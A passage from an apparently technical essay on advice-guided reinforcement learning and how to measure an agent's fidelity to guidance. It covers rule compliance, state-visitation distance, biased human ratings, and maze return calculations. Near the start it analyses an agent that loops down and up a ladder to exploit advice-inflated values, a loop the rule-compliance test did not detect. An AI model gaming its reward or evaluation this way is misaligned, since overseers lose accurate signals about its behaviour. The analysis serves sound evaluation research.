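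The fixed rule was to go up whenever the agent was on a ladder, and the program raised the estimated value of that move. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in this loop.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the program always keeps the value of going up at least δ above the value of going down, and either move leaves the agent on the ladder. If V is the value of being on the ladder, going down is worth γV and going up is worth γV + δ. V therefore equals γV + δ, which gives

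V = δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 makes the ladder worth 10 even if climbing it earns no reward, so an agent at the top has a reason to go back down.

Golivand and colleagues report that this advice seriously harmed learning, yet the agent with only the fixed rule satisfied 100% of the rules in the table. Either the loop did not occur in that test or the rules did not detect it.

### Choosing a fidelity measure

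*Rules obeyed* is the easiest measure to interpret when the provider can state the requirement precisely. Researchers should count only situations where a rule applies, because an agent that never enters the kitchen cannot break a rule about the kitchen. They should also report important rules separately, since one forbidden action may matter more than ten minor lapses.

If the requirement limits a measurable cost, such as the number of collisions, an evaluation can follow *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), which compares the agent's expected total cost with the limit and counts the steps the agent needs to become safe.

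*Difference in states visited* can reveal changes that nobody wrote a rule about. One measure is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |d(s) − d′(s)|,

where d(s) is the share of time the trained agent spends in state s and d′(s) is the share under the intended behaviour. It ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap.

In the maze, the intended route visits D, returns to S and then takes the detour. If each visit counts equally, including those to the start and the goal, an agent that skips D has a distance of 0.19 from this route. An agent that enters D and stays there for the same number of steps has a distance of 0.78. The first agent's distance is much smaller, even though it ignored the only request about how to reach the goal. The measure weights states by time spent, not by importance, so it works best alongside limits on particular states, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's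 expectation sets.

The intended behaviour must also be possible. If the provider wants the agent to go through the walled-up door, even an agent that follows the guidance as closely as possible will have a distance above zero.

*Human judgement* can cover intentions that are hard to write down, such as moving considerately around people. But when people rate an agent they advised, their opinion of their own advice may affect the rating. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who recommended actions rated the agent higher for following advice than people who judged its past actions did, and they also thought their own advice was more accurate. The ratings alone don't establish bias, because the agent may have followed one kind of advice better. To reduce bias, researchers could show raters recordings of guided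 and unguided agents in random order, without saying which is which.

### When the manner matters

If the provider needs the agent to act in a certain way, that requirement should be part of the task reward or a constraint. In the maze, a one-time task reward above 0.112 for entering D makes the visit worthwhile. With a reward of 0.2, visiting D and then taking the detour is worth 0.678, compared with 0.590 for skipping D. If the agent could collect the reward on every visit, it might keep leaving and re-entering D instead.

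Constraining the agent to visit D before the goal avoids having to choose a reward for the visit. But both the reward and the constraint remove the protection that policy invariance gave against a mistaken provider. If the provider wants the agent to visit D because of a smoke alarm that is actually in another room, the agent will keep visiting D needlessly, and more training won't correct it.

Researchers can show the provider this loss by training agents with and without the requirement and comparing their returns on the original task. In the maze, the provider would then decide whether checking D is worth losing 0.112, about 19% of the best return.
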